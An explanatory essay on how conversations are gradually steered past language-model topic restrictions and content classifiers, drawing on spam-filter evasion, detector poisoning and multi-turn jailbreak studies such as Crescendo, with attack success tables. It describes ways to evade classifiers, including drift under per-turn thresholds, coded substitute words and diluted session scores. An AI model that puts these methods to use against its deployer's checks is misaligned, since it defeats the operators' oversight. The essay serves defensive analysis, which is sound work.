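# Gradual steering of conversations past content classifiers, and whether topic restrictions on language models can be certified

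## What a topic restriction is and how a conversation moves past it

A large language model is a program that has learned, from an enormous body of text, to produce plausible continuations of whatever text it receives. It is most familiar as a chat assistant, and can usually discuss mortgages, sonnets and tax law with equal fluency. Many organisations that offer one to the public want it to cover far fewer subjects. A bank, for example, wants an assistant that talks about banking, so it imposes a topic restriction, a rule that the model answers only on stated subjects and refuses all others. Everything outside those subjects is off-topic (papers often say "out-of-domain").

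Companies restrict a model's topics for mostly mundane reasons. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, mention that users may treat a company's assistant as a free general-purpose model and run up its computing bill, that embarrassing replies may reach the newspapers, and that deployers may have a legal duty to validate a system, which they can hardly do if it will discuss anything.

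One way these restrictions fail is gradual steering, in which a user moves the conversation towards a refused subject in steps that each look acceptable. A turn here means one user message and the model's reply, and a session is one continuous conversation. Conversations can also drift this way without an attacker. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports that voice assistants for older adults' care drifted from their set role in 160 of 449 sessions. In the sessions on physical wellness, the share of assistant turns showing drift rose from 3% in the first tenth of the conversation to 38% roughly two thirds of the way through.

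### How a deployer sets the restriction

The easiest way to restrict a model's topics is to state the restriction in the system prompt, which is text that the deployer writes and the model receives before every conversation. The system prompts that *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) uses to test off-topic refusal give the assistant a primary role, a list of allowed behaviours, a list of forbidden ones, rules for resisting manipulation, a stock reply for anything out of scope, and some worked examples. Lists of forbidden subjects tend to be short, so the model has to infer most of the boundary. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) analysed a set of machine-written system prompts and found five or six instructions about the flow of the conversation for every one that ruled a subject out.

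*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) found that instructions in the system prompt were not enough to restrict small open models of seven or eight billion parameters. In one comparison, where the permitted work was a group of classification and text-generation tasks, the system prompt alone produced refusals for 70% of requests from one set of excluded tasks and 42% from a more varied second set. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) reported a much better result with a larger model, GPT-4o, which caught 97% of off-topic requests when instructed in the prompt. But those requests were synthetic and often blatant, such as asking a healthcare assistant for a Python program. The two findings seem compatible, since instructions work better with stronger models, at least when the request is obviously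 out of place.

A deployer with access to the model's parameters can also train it to refuse. Yunis and colleagues tested several ways of doing this:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model sees permitted requests with good answers and excluded requests with the answer "I cannot answer that."
- Preference training shows it both replies to the same request and rewards the right one.
- A method called Circuit Breakers alters the model's internal representations of excluded requests, pushing them at right angles to where they used to lie, so that a normal answer falls apart.

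In the comparison above, Circuit Breakers raised the two refusal figures to 100% and 79%, and wrongly refused about as many permitted requests as the system prompt did (10%). Fine-tuning did best when the training examples of excluded requests were diverse, which matters because nobody can list everything a bank's assistant should decline to discuss.

The remaining option is to leave the model unchanged and add a content classifier, a separate model that labels messages or replies as allowed or not. An input classifier labels what the user sends. In NVIDIA's *Topic Control*, a commercial example, the deployer writes the rules in plain language ("Do not provide any information on non-company products or services") and the classifier outputs "on-topic" or "off-topic". Chua and colleagues built a classifier that takes one system prompt and one user message and returns the probability that the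 message is off-topic. They left multi-turn conversations to future work.

An output classifier judges only the reply. This is appealing for topic restrictions, since a reply about trench warfare is about trench warfare however the conversation got there. But a reply may make no sense on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who got a model to swap sensitive terms for innocent ones, so that the output looked harmless to anyone who had not read the input. The paper's remedy is the exchange classifier, which judges a reply together with the conversation that led to it. Anthropic has since tested it on production traffic.

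### Off-topic is a different thing from harmful

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as help with weapons, and that refusal should hold wherever the model runs. A topic restriction, by contrast, depends on the deployment. Chua and colleagues define off-topic as irrelevant to the domain or scope in the system prompt, so a request for Python code is fine for a programming tutor but off-topic for a clinic's assistant. If the system prompt permits nearly anything, almost no request is off-topic.

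Most off-topic answers hurt no one, so it isn't obvious that they are safety failures. Lei and colleagues argue that an agent which answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control", and they treat the lapse as a sign that its guardrails are weak in general. This inference is doubtful, since a model might help a bank customer with a school essay and still refuse to help with a weapon because its developer trained the second refusal separately. The commercial reasons for wanting a restriction don't depend on the inference.

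In practice the two kinds of refusal share methods and test sets. Chua and colleagues paired harmful requests from the HarmBench collection with randomly chosen system prompts for specialised assistants, and the better of their two topic classifiers flagged 99% of the requests as off-topic. Sreedhar and colleagues trained a model only to stay on topic, and on one standard test it spotted toxic messages about as well as Llama Guard, a purpose-built safety classifier. The two models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.54 and 0.55.

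Harmful requests and off-topic requests overlap only partly. Random pairing makes almost any harmful request off-topic by construction, but a request to a medical assistant for a dangerous dose would be both harmful and on topic, so a topic classifier should not flag it. Much of the research on gradual steering also measures harmful content, so applying it to topic restrictions takes an extra step. My guess is weak evidence here, but it seems fairly clear that harmless off-topic content is easier to elicit, because a weapons request runs into both the model's trained refusal and the deployer's rule, while a request for a history essay runs into only the deployer's rule.

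### A bank's assistant and a school essay

Suppose a bank restricts its assistant to the bank's own products, and a student wants it to do some homework. The bank runs each message through a sentence encoder, a program that turns text into a direction in space so that texts on similar subjects point in similar directions. Cosine distance, the usual measure of how far apart two texts are, is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their directions. It is 0 for the same direction, 1 for a right angle and 2 for opposite directions. The angles below are invented, and each step in the conversation turns the direction the same way.

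| Turn | What the user asks about | Angle from banking | Distance from banking | Change from previous turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which savings account pays most | 10° | 0.02 | – |
| 2 | Whether inflation will eat up the interest | 30° | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 3 | When inflation was at its worst in the last century | 50° | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 4 | How governments paid for the First World War | 75° | 0.74 | 0.09 |
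| 5 | A school essay on the causes of that war | 100° | 1.17 | 0.09 |

The bank might adopt a rule that flags any message more than 0.30 from the previous one. This rule never fires, because the largest change in the table is 0.09. If the student had gone straight from savings accounts to the essay, the change would have been 1.00 and the rule would have fired. A second rule, which flags any message more than 0.50 from the permitted subject, fires at turns 4 and 5.

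Tightening the first rule helps little because, for small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, so *n* equal steps in one direction end up about *n*² times as far away as a single step. A threshold of 0.30 allows a change of about 45 degrees per turn, so the student can reach a right angle in two turns. If the bank cut the threshold to 0.05, the student would need five. The lower threshold would also refuse an honest customer who went from savings accounts to mortgages, if those topics were, say, 40 degrees apart, which is a cosine distance of 0.23.

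Both rules have counterparts in the literature. *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of topic-shift detection, which is determining whether the current message changes the topic compared with the preceding turns. This suits the paper's aim of stopping models from carrying stale context into a new subject, but as a guard against gradual steering it has the same weakness as the bank's first rule. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) instead measures the cosine distance between the current state of the conversation and a fixed anchor.

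Mishra and colleagues measure distance from the purpose the user declares at the start of the session, but a deployer enforcing a topic restriction would want to measure it from the permitted subject. Otherwise a customer who moved from savings to mortgages would count as drifting, and a user who started near the boundary could cross it with less measured drift. They call the distance a weak but general indicator and don't let it trigger an intervention alone. That caution seems right, because any saver might ask the question in turn 2, and if the bank sells government bonds, even turn 4 may deserve an answer.

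### Two ways a turn-by-turn check fails

Suppose the bank has only the first rule, the essay goes through, and the student then types "now do the same for the other side". Taken alone, this message doesn't mention a topic. An encoder might place such generic words 57 degrees from banking, which gives a distance of 0.46, and 43 degrees from the essay request, which gives a change of 0.27. Both values are below their thresholds, so the message would go through even if the bank added the second rule at this point. The student wants a second essay on the war, but only the earlier turns show this.

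In *CoSafe*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) built 1,400 short dialogues on this principle, each ending in a harmful question that refers back to something earlier. They gave the models they tested the whole dialogue. Llama 2's rate of harmful replies rose from 14.5% for the plain question to 39.4% for the dialogue version, while Llama 3's fell from 34.9% to 11%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the additional context sometimes helped a model recognise the danger, but a classifier that receives only the last message doesn't have that context.

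The natural fix, giving the classifier or the model itself the full history, runs into the other failure, because a history that leads smoothly up to a request can make the request look like the obvious next step. Sreedhar and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has just confirmed a flight to Miami. It can easily recognise a request for a good novel as a change of subject, but a question about the best beaches near Miami sounds like part of the same conversation. Off-topic questions written by people were closer to the preceding turn than machine-written ones, and harder to spot. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, deflected 74% of the machine-written questions and 53% of the human-written ones.

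Models also seem to handle changes of topic worse as a conversation gets longer. When Sreedhar and colleagues placed off-topic questions at different points in 20 conversations, the open model Mixtral engaged with 26% of them at the first turn and 52% at the ninth. GPT-4 Turbo's rate rose only from 14% to 19%. Sinha and colleagues spliced unrelated conversations together and found that models got worse at detecting the change of subject the later it came, even though it was abrupt.

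*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examines what happens inside models during Crescendo, a published method of gradually steering a conversation towards harmful content. When the models were given the whole conversation, their internal representations of the final, harmful reply were closer to those of benign text than to those of harmful text. When they were given only the last turn, the representations formed a separate cluster. The paper suggests this may explain why the method works. The finding concerns the model that writes the reply and may not hold for a separate classifier reading the same history.

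Mishra and colleagues define the general problem using a risk score for each turn, computed from that turn alone. A session shows what they call conversational risk accumulation if it violates the policy as a whole, every turn scores below the turn threshold, and some scoring function that also uses the history would cross its own threshold. The last condition is convenient for people who build detectors, but it excludes sessions that violate the policy without being detected by any history-based score. A deployer would presumably want to know about those too.

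### What each side sees, and how to count the errors

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and what the defender can use. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of attacks that unfold over several turns, sets out a threat model that fits topic restrictions with little change. The attacker sends messages, reads the replies and adapts. The attacker sees only the replies in the usual "black-box" case, and also the model's internal signals in the "white-box" case. The attacker cannot alter the model, its safety training data or the systems it runs on. The attacker can learn from each refusal roughly where the restriction begins, and may rephrase, try another route or open a new session.

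An attack succeeds if a judge scores the output at or above a set threshold on any turn within a fixed number of turns. The judge is part of the experiment and is used afterwards to measure what happened. The defender has only the deployed content classifier. Li and colleagues keep the two separate because a classifier that shared the judge's mistakes would look better than it was.

A classifier's observation scope is how much it can examine at once. At turn scope, it inspects the current message, the reply, or both. At session scope, it inspects the full history of one conversation. At cross-session scope, it can link several sessions and examine them together, which a bank can do for customers who have logged in but probably can't for anonymous visitors. A wider scope makes more information available but doesn't ensure that the classifier uses it, since a classifier could receive the entire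 session and still apply the rule that compares each message with the previous one.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the refused content, as scored by a stated judge. The scoring method matters a great deal. Yu and colleagues use the same name for the proportional drop in a harmlessness score between the plain question and the dialogue. On that measure, Llama 3 has an attack success rate of 30.5% even though its harmful replies became rarer. The number of attempts matters too. If each session succeeded independently with a probability of 1%, a user who opened 100 sessions would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

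The false refusal rate is the share of permitted requests or replies that the system wrongly refuses. An assistant that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless, so neither rate means much without the other. Chua and colleagues note that lowering the probability threshold at which their classifier flags a request catches more off-topic requests but also turns away more legitimate ones. In their experience, deployers settle on a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. False refusals also add up over a conversation. A classifier that wrongly refused 0.5% of permitted messages, independently each time, would interrupt nearly one in ten legitimate 20-turn sessions.

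Both rates describe attempts that somebody has already made. A certificate would have to give an upper bound, proved or statistically supported, on how often the assistant goes off-topic. That bound would have to cover every conversation the threat model allows, including those nobody has tried. The certificate would also have to state the assumptions behind the bound and whether it counts single replies, as in the domain certification that Emde and colleagues propose, or whole sessions.

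## The record from spam filtering and content moderation

Email providers and social networks dealt with people who adapt to classifiers long before companies offered chat assistants. Their history is good evidence that evasion recurs, and it gives some idea of how many added words and test messages evaders need and how much mail filters wrongly block. We can't derive an attack success rate for a present-day system from it, because early spam filters counted words, whereas a modern content classifier is often a language model itself, and most published figures describe one trick tried on one data set.

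### How innocent words outweigh a sales pitch

The usual statistical spam filter of the early 2000s was naive Bayes. It learns from labelled mail how often each word turns up in spam and in legitimate messages, then adds up the evidence in a new message word by word:

log-odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each word then adds a positive amount to the sum if it is more frequent in spam than in legitimate mail, and a negative amount if it is less frequent. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The method is called "naive" because it treats the words in a message as independent of one another.

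Suppose the threshold is zero, or even odds, and an advertisement for pills scores 4.0. With natural logarithms, the odds of spam are about 55 to 1. The spammer appends ordinary words to the advertisement, each of which subtracts 0.4 because it is about one and a half times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Ten of these words bring the score to 4.0 − 10 × 0.4 = 0, which no longer exceeds the threshold, so the message gets through. A human reader would still see the advertisement, with some stray words at the bottom.

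Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, estimated how many added words would get half of the currently blocked spam past each of two filters. They trained both filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both add up a weight for each word, but maximum entropy training chooses the weights that best separate spam from legitimate mail.

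Adding random dictionary words to a message made it look more like spam, because spammers were already padding their messages with them. Adding common English words helped, but it took between 850 and 2,100 of them. Words that were common in ordinary text but rare in spam worked much better, and attackers did better still if they could also send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked.

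| What the attacker does | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public text, with no test messages | 112 | 149 |
| Uses test messages to find words that help | 59 (3,083 tests) | 20 (4,262 tests) |
| Uses test messages to find the words that help most | 29 (61,982 tests) | 9 (68,987 tests) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter on ordinary mail, but it was easier to fool for an attacker who could send test messages, because it gave a few words very large weights. Accuracy with ordinary customers is therefore probably not enough to justify choosing one topic classifier over another.

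Whether 60,000 test messages is too many depends on the payoff. Lowd and Meek think 100,000 would be reasonable for getting ten million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts. The filters in these tests wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail, though some of those errors came from mislabelled messages. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried a rate of 5%, the filters were more vulnerable to added words.

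They considered several defences. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could work the words into plausible text, and they suggested in 2005 that a language model might help with this. The filter could give inconsistent answers to confuse anyone testing it, but the attacker could average over more tests, and the filter would make more mistakes on everyone's mail.

Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, which was frequent retraining. Before retraining, the attacks reduced the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had originally. However, the training and test messages drew their added words from the same lists, so the result shows only that a filter can recover from a list it has seen. A spammer could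 switch to a new list, and Lowd and Meek acknowledge that they "assume (and hope!)" that retraining is faster than the search for new words.

### The filter and the spammer as players in a game

A year earlier, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, had tried to anticipate how spammers would react to a filter. They treat spam filtering as a game in which each side has costs and payoffs. The spammer gains when a message gets through, but each change to the message has a cost. If every disguise that would get past the filter costs more than it would gain, the spammer has no reason to disguise the message.

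In the simplest version, each added word subtracts 1 from the spammer's payoff and a delivered message adds 20, so the spammer will add as many as 20 words. If each word lowers the score by 0.4, as in the example above, 20 words would be enough for any message scoring up to 8.0. More generally, the spammer wants the set of changes that reduces the payoff least while lowering the log-odds by at least the gap between the message's score and the threshold. This is a version of the knapsack problem, the task of choosing items under a budget, and solving it exactly can take impractically long. Dalvi and colleagues approximate the solution by rounding the log-odds to whole steps and building it up one word at a time.

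A filter that knows how the spammer will behave can then reason backwards. Let A(x) be the disguised version of a spam message x. When a message x′ arrives, the filter finds every piece of spam that the spammer would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x for which A(x) = x′

An innocent-looking message can therefore count as likely spam if it is just what a disguised advertisement would look like.

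Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages, and it missed all 481 once the simulated spammer could add words. A filter designed to account for the spammer's changes missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail, whereas the ordinary filter had blocked two legitimate messages. The improvement was smaller when the spammer replaced words with synonyms. The ordinary filter then missed 408 spam messages, and the redesigned filter missed 164.

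The near-perfect recovery depends on assuming that each side knows the other's costs and payoffs, that the spammer knows the filter's word probabilities exactly, and that the spammer doesn't realise the filter has adapted. Lowd and Meek call these assumptions unrealistic, which seems fair. The experiment shows that a good model of the attacker can help a filter a great deal, but deployers rarely have one.

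Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep taking turns. They proved that a restricted version of the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In that version, each change to a message is either impossible for the spammer or carries a penalty of one unit. They left the general case open. In the repeated simulation with added words, the two sides never settled. Spammers overused the most innocent-looking words, the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam, and the spammers dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, so the spammers went back to them, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Measuring the attack success rate only straight after an update would have missed one of those levels.

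### Teaching a detector to accept more each week

Frequent retraining has its own weakness because some of the new training data comes from the attacker. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviews an early test in which training on doctored spam biased a filter towards calling messages spam, so it blocked more legitimate mail. One remedy proposed there was to treat common words as neutral, because an attacker can easily guess them. In the worked example, each of those words would then subtract nothing.

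An attacker can also slowly push a detector the other way, towards accepting too much. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied this in *Antidote*, using a detector that monitored Abilene, an American research network, for denial-of-service attacks, which are floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a target. The detector used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which data vary most. It treated variation along those directions as normal and flagged traffic that didn't fit. In the study, the detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding whatever it had flagged.

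Someone who plans to flood a route first sends a little junk traffic along it, then sends more each week, so the detector's baseline for normal traffic shifts to include more variation on that route. Each week's detector also filters the next week's training data, so if it is slightly too tolerant, it lets in more junk and makes the next detector more tolerant still. Rubinstein and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" attack, after the folk tale about a frog that stays in a pot because the water warms slowly.

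Without an attack, the detector missed 3.67% of the simulated floods. When the attacker increased traffic on the targeted links by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% after three weeks. The group had first published this 50% result in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008). At 15% a week, the detector missed more than 70% after three weeks. To make it miss 50% within one week, the attacker had to raise average traffic by about 18%.

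Three weekly rises of 5% compound to about 16%, so going slowly doesn't seem to have reduced the final traffic level by much. The slower schedules did make the junk harder to detect, and the detector discarded only about 5% of it. Under the 15% schedule, it discarded much more at first, but after a month it had learned to accept this traffic too.

The multi-week figures come from simulated traffic with a steady weekly pattern. The real Abilene data changed so much from week to week that the detector often performed badly even without an attack. The 50% figure therefore demonstrates the mechanism under clean conditions, but doesn't estimate the rate on working networks.

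Rubinstein and colleagues responded by making the detector less sensitive to extreme values. Ordinary principal component analysis measures spread by the standard deviation, which a few large values can inflate. They replaced it with the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the values' distances from their own median. For the readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the median absolute deviation is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.6. If an attacker changes the 12 to 100, the median absolute deviation is still 1, but the standard deviation rises to about 40. The new detector also used medians to set the threshold for raising an alarm.

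With traffic growing by 2% a week, the original detector missed more than half of the floods after ten weeks, while the new one missed fewer than 20%. When traffic grew faster, the new detector's miss rate rose at first and later fell, because the detector discarded more of the junk as the junk grew. An attacker who controls more than half of the data can still move a median anywhere.

Some detectors may be harder to poison. Autoencoders are neural networks that learn to reproduce normal data and flag whatever they reproduce badly. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, used them to monitor industrial control systems and found them more resistant to gradual poisoning.

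The bank's first rule in the previous section, which compares each message only with the one before, is like a detector that retrains after every turn on a single example. A deployer that retrains its topic classifier on recent conversations could also face the boiling frog attack in its original form. If it labeled every conversation that passed the classifier as acceptable, training on the off-topic ones that slipped through would make the next version let through more. A fixed set of examples that users can't influence would guard against this, although the deployer would have to update it by hand whenever the bank launched a new product.

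### Banned words and their replacements

On social networks, people evading moderation have mostly wanted to reach one another rather than sell something. Instagram blocked searches for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. *Thyghgapp* (Chancellor et al., 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to see how users responded. They respelled the blocked tags, as the paper's title illustrates, and the spellings became more elaborate over time. Communities that formed around the new spellings were also more active.

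Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports that posts under the respelled tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community. This evidence doesn't establish the further claim in the full headline that bans make things worse. People who seek out a misspelled tag were probably more committed to begin with, so their posts would look worse even if the ban had changed nobody's behaviour. The researchers suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing links to help organisations, or offering recovery-related terms in the search box.

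Two years later, Flow's *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reported that users had begun to avoid hashtags and other textual clues altogether. A longer list of banned words would not have caught those posts.

*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok. Users on all three expressed concern and looked for support in similar ways, but platforms with weaker moderation, such as Twitter/X, allowed echo chambers to form that amplified the promotion of eating disorders. The platforms differ in many other respects, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of moderation. Its findings are still compatible with those from Instagram, because a rule that determined users get around can keep material away from people who weren't looking for it.

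Small changes in spelling have been enough to sharply lower an automated toxicity score. Hosseini and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, tested a service that rates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. When they doubled a letter or put a full stop inside an insult, the scores of several comments fell from above 80% to 20% or less, although any reader would still have recognised the insult. The service also made the opposite mistake, giving high scores to comments that negated an insult. The researchers chose these examples and tested them on the 2017 version of the service, so the results show that the weakness existed and was easy to exploit, but not how often toxic comments escaped detection.

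### Harm that only the whole conversation reveals

A moderator can inspect a spam email or a respelled hashtag as a single item. Grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them, is harder to detect because many of the messages would be unremarkable between friends. Much of the early research classified complete chat logs, which may help an investigator but comes too late to protect the child.

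Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021), in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, argued that a system should decide after each message whether to raise an alarm or wait for more evidence. They scored systems on how early they raised correct alarms as well as on accuracy, since an alarm on the last message is of little use. Many of the grooming conversations in this field's datasets come from operations in which adult volunteers posed as children, and a volunteer who is trying to gather evidence may not write as a child would.

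Early alarms can also be mostly false when the harm is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of a million chats involve grooming, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred would be right. A bank would face the same problem if few of its customers were trying to steer the assistant. Even if a detector performs well on a test set in which half the examples are attacks, nearly all the customers it interrupts could be honest.

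Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations Gone Awry*, looked for warning signs even earlier. They collected discussions between Wikipedia editors that began politely and ended in a personal attack, and paired each with a discussion from the same talk page that stayed civil. The task was to predict from only the first comment and reply which discussion in each pair would end in an attack. Direct questions and comments that opened with "you" were more common in the discussions that ended in attacks, while thanks, greetings and hedged statements were more common in the civil ones.

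People who tried the task were right 72% of the time. The paper's models, which used cues like these, were right a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The first exchange therefore contains some information about where a conversation is going, but not much. The editors also weren't trying to hide anything. A user who wants to lead an assistant off its subject has good reason to open like an ordinary customer, and would presumably be harder to spot.

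### What carries over to a language model

Probing works almost the same way on chat assistants. A spammer had to send test messages and check which ones arrived, whereas someone talking to an assistant sees each refusal within seconds and can rephrase at once. Lowd and Meek's experiments used thousands of tests to find individual words with useful weights, so that number doesn't indicate how many tests a chat user would need.

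Coded vocabulary also carries over to language models, and may be easier to use in a chat. Members of a community have to learn a code word from one another, so a moderator who watches the community can learn it too. A user can agree on a substitute word with a model within a single session, as in the attacks that led Cunningham and colleagues to the exchange classifier, and no list of known code words would contain it.

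The arithmetic of added words is less directly relevant, because modern classifiers don't add up one fixed weight per word. Ten innocent words at the end of a message may make no difference to them. But ordinary turns could still dilute the score for a whole session. If a detector averaged scores over all turns, nine turns at 0.1 and one at 0.9 would average 0.18, which would hide the off-topic turn.

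Where the comparison with spam breaks down is in who writes the text that the classifier reads. Dalvi and colleagues call classification "stateless", which fits email well. The spammer turns x into A(x), the filter judges A(x), and the next message starts afresh. In a chat, the user's message at turn *t*, written *u*ₜ, joins a history *h*ₜ₋₁. The model *M* produces a reply from both, and the reply becomes part of the history for the next turn:

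*r*ₜ = *M*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *u*ₜ)

*h*ₜ = (*h*ₜ₋₁, *u*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

The user writes only *u*ₜ, but can choose it to draw out a particular reply. Once the bank's assistant has explained how governments paid for the First World War, the history contains several of the assistant's own paragraphs on the war, and a request for an essay follows naturally. A spammer had to supply all the innocent text in an email, but here the model supplies much of it.

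This also makes it hard to reuse Dalvi and colleagues' backwards reasoning. Their filter could search for the original advertisement behind a disguised message because there was one, and each change to it carried a known penalty for the sender. A steered conversation needn't have an original. The user may not have planned the route in advance, and the easiest next step depends on the model's last reply, which could have been different.

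Grooming and quarrels between editors are more like steering an assistant, since what each person writes affects what the other writes next. But both sides are people, who remember how the last conversation went. Someone who fails to steer an assistant can usually open a new session and try again with a model that doesn't remember the first attempt.

The deployer of a chat assistant has an advantage over an email provider. A spam filter can check only what the spammer sends, and the spammer can disguise all of it. A user who steers an assistant off topic wants off-topic content back, so that content must eventually appear, encoded or in plain words, in a reply that the deployer can check before sending.

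Hotmail had better access to examples of its own failures than a bank would have with its assistant. Hotmail could retrain its filters because users volunteered to label the mail they received. A student who gets a history essay out of a bank's assistant is unlikely to report it, so the bank would have to find most of its missed cases itself.

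## Controlled experiments on why gradual steering works

A language model will often refuse a request made outright and then grant it at the end of a conversation that led up to it. There are three main explanations:

- Accumulation: a long conversation weakens a model's refusals, whatever it contains.
- Organisation: the choice and order of the steps matter, because a good sequence makes each request look like a natural continuation.
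- Search budget: many turns give the user many tries, and each reply helps the user choose the next message.

These explanations call for different defences. If gradual steering worked only through accumulation, a bank could end every session after a few turns. If it worked because of the extra tries, the bank could limit how often a user may retry after a refusal. Neither limit would help much against a well-organised sequence that needs only a few turns and never triggers a refusal.

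Researchers try to distinguish between the explanations with ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method and keep the rest fixed. If the method then works less often, that part contributed to its success, at least for the models, requests and judge tested. Ablations can't show how often real users steer assistants this way, because the researchers hold the conversations themselves. The results may also not hold for newer models. Nearly all of these experiments try to elicit harmful content ("jailbreaking").

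### From a sales tactic to Crescendo

In an early psychology study, researchers telephoned housewives in California and asked a few questions about household products. Three days later, they asked the same women to let five or six men spend two hours going through their cupboards. Those who had answered the questions were more than twice as likely to agree as women who heard only the larger request. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect.

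*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) compares its Crescendo method to the foot-in-the-door tactic. Crescendo opens with a harmless question related to the goal, then builds on the model's own replies. The comparison is only an analogy. People may agree to a larger request because they feel obliged to carry on, whereas the paper suggests that models tend to follow patterns and pay attention to recent text, especially text they wrote themselves.

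They ran a small ablation on Llama 2 70B, using a three-message conversation that ended in a request for a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather than "I", which usually opened a refusal. The estimate was 99.9% with all three messages and 17.3% without the first. It fell below 1% when they kept the first two messages but changed the last to name the word instead of referring back to it.

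That last result is hard to explain by accumulation alone, because the conversation before the final request was the same. But another of their tests suggests that accumulation does matter. When they gave the model its own previous reply one sentence at a time, compliance generally became more likely as the related text built up, and it still reached 100% when they left out the most influential sentence. Both tests used one conversation and one model, so they are more useful for suggesting explanations than for choosing between them.

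### Changing the steps but not the number of turns

Li and colleagues set out to test accumulation against organisation more systematically. In their first experiment they took 100 harmful requests and tried three approaches on four models. They asked directly, they rephrased the same request up to ten times after refusals, or they began with safe, related subjects and gradually moved towards the request, also within ten turns. These are the attack success rates:

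| Approach | Llama-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
| Repeated rephrasing | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Gradual escalation | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |

If every try had an independent 12% chance of success against GPT-4o, at least one of ten tries would succeed about 72% of the time, but rephrasing succeeded only 18% of the time. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the search explanation. Part of the shortfall is because some requests are harder than others. A model that has refused once in a conversation probably also tends to go on refusing.

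The experiment is less decisive about accumulation. The rephrasing conversations contained mostly refusals and the escalating ones mostly helpful answers, so they differed in more than their organisation. Refusals are also usually short, so ten turns of them may contain much less text than ten turns of answers. A better control would have been a long, friendly conversation about something unrelated, followed by the harmful request. If that had also failed to get a harmful answer, accumulation would look like a much weaker explanation.

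A second experiment tested the order of the steps. Li and colleagues asked preparatory questions, labelled by how malicious they were, before making one of 50 harmful requests. They arranged the preparatory questions in rising order of malice, repeated mild ones, or mixed the levels at random, always keeping the number of turns the same.

| Order of steps | Vicuna-7b | Vicuna-13b | Mistral | ChatGLM | Qwen2 | Llama-3 | Gemma-2-9B |
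|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 96% | 100% | 100% | 74% | 100% | 82% | 72% |
| Mild, repeated | 96% | 100% | 90% | 66% | 96% | 46% | 48% |
| Random | 24% | 28% | 100% | 60% | 94% | 48% | 66% |

Li and colleagues write that the rising order achieved the strongest results "across all models", but it clearly beat both alternatives only on Llama-3. It never did worse than either alternative, but it tied with mild repetition on both Vicuna models and with random order on Mistral. On Qwen2 it led mild repetition by 4 points, which is two requests out of 50. On ChatGLM and Gemma, where success rates were around 70%, a gap of less than about 18 points could easily be chance if we treat the runs as independent.

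So the general claim doesn't hold as stated. Li and colleagues more cautiously conclude that the results are consistent with organisation having an effect beyond the volume of context, which seems right. The best evidence against pure accumulation comes from the two Vicuna models, where conversations with the same number of turns succeeded about a quarter of the time in random order and nearly always in the other two orders.

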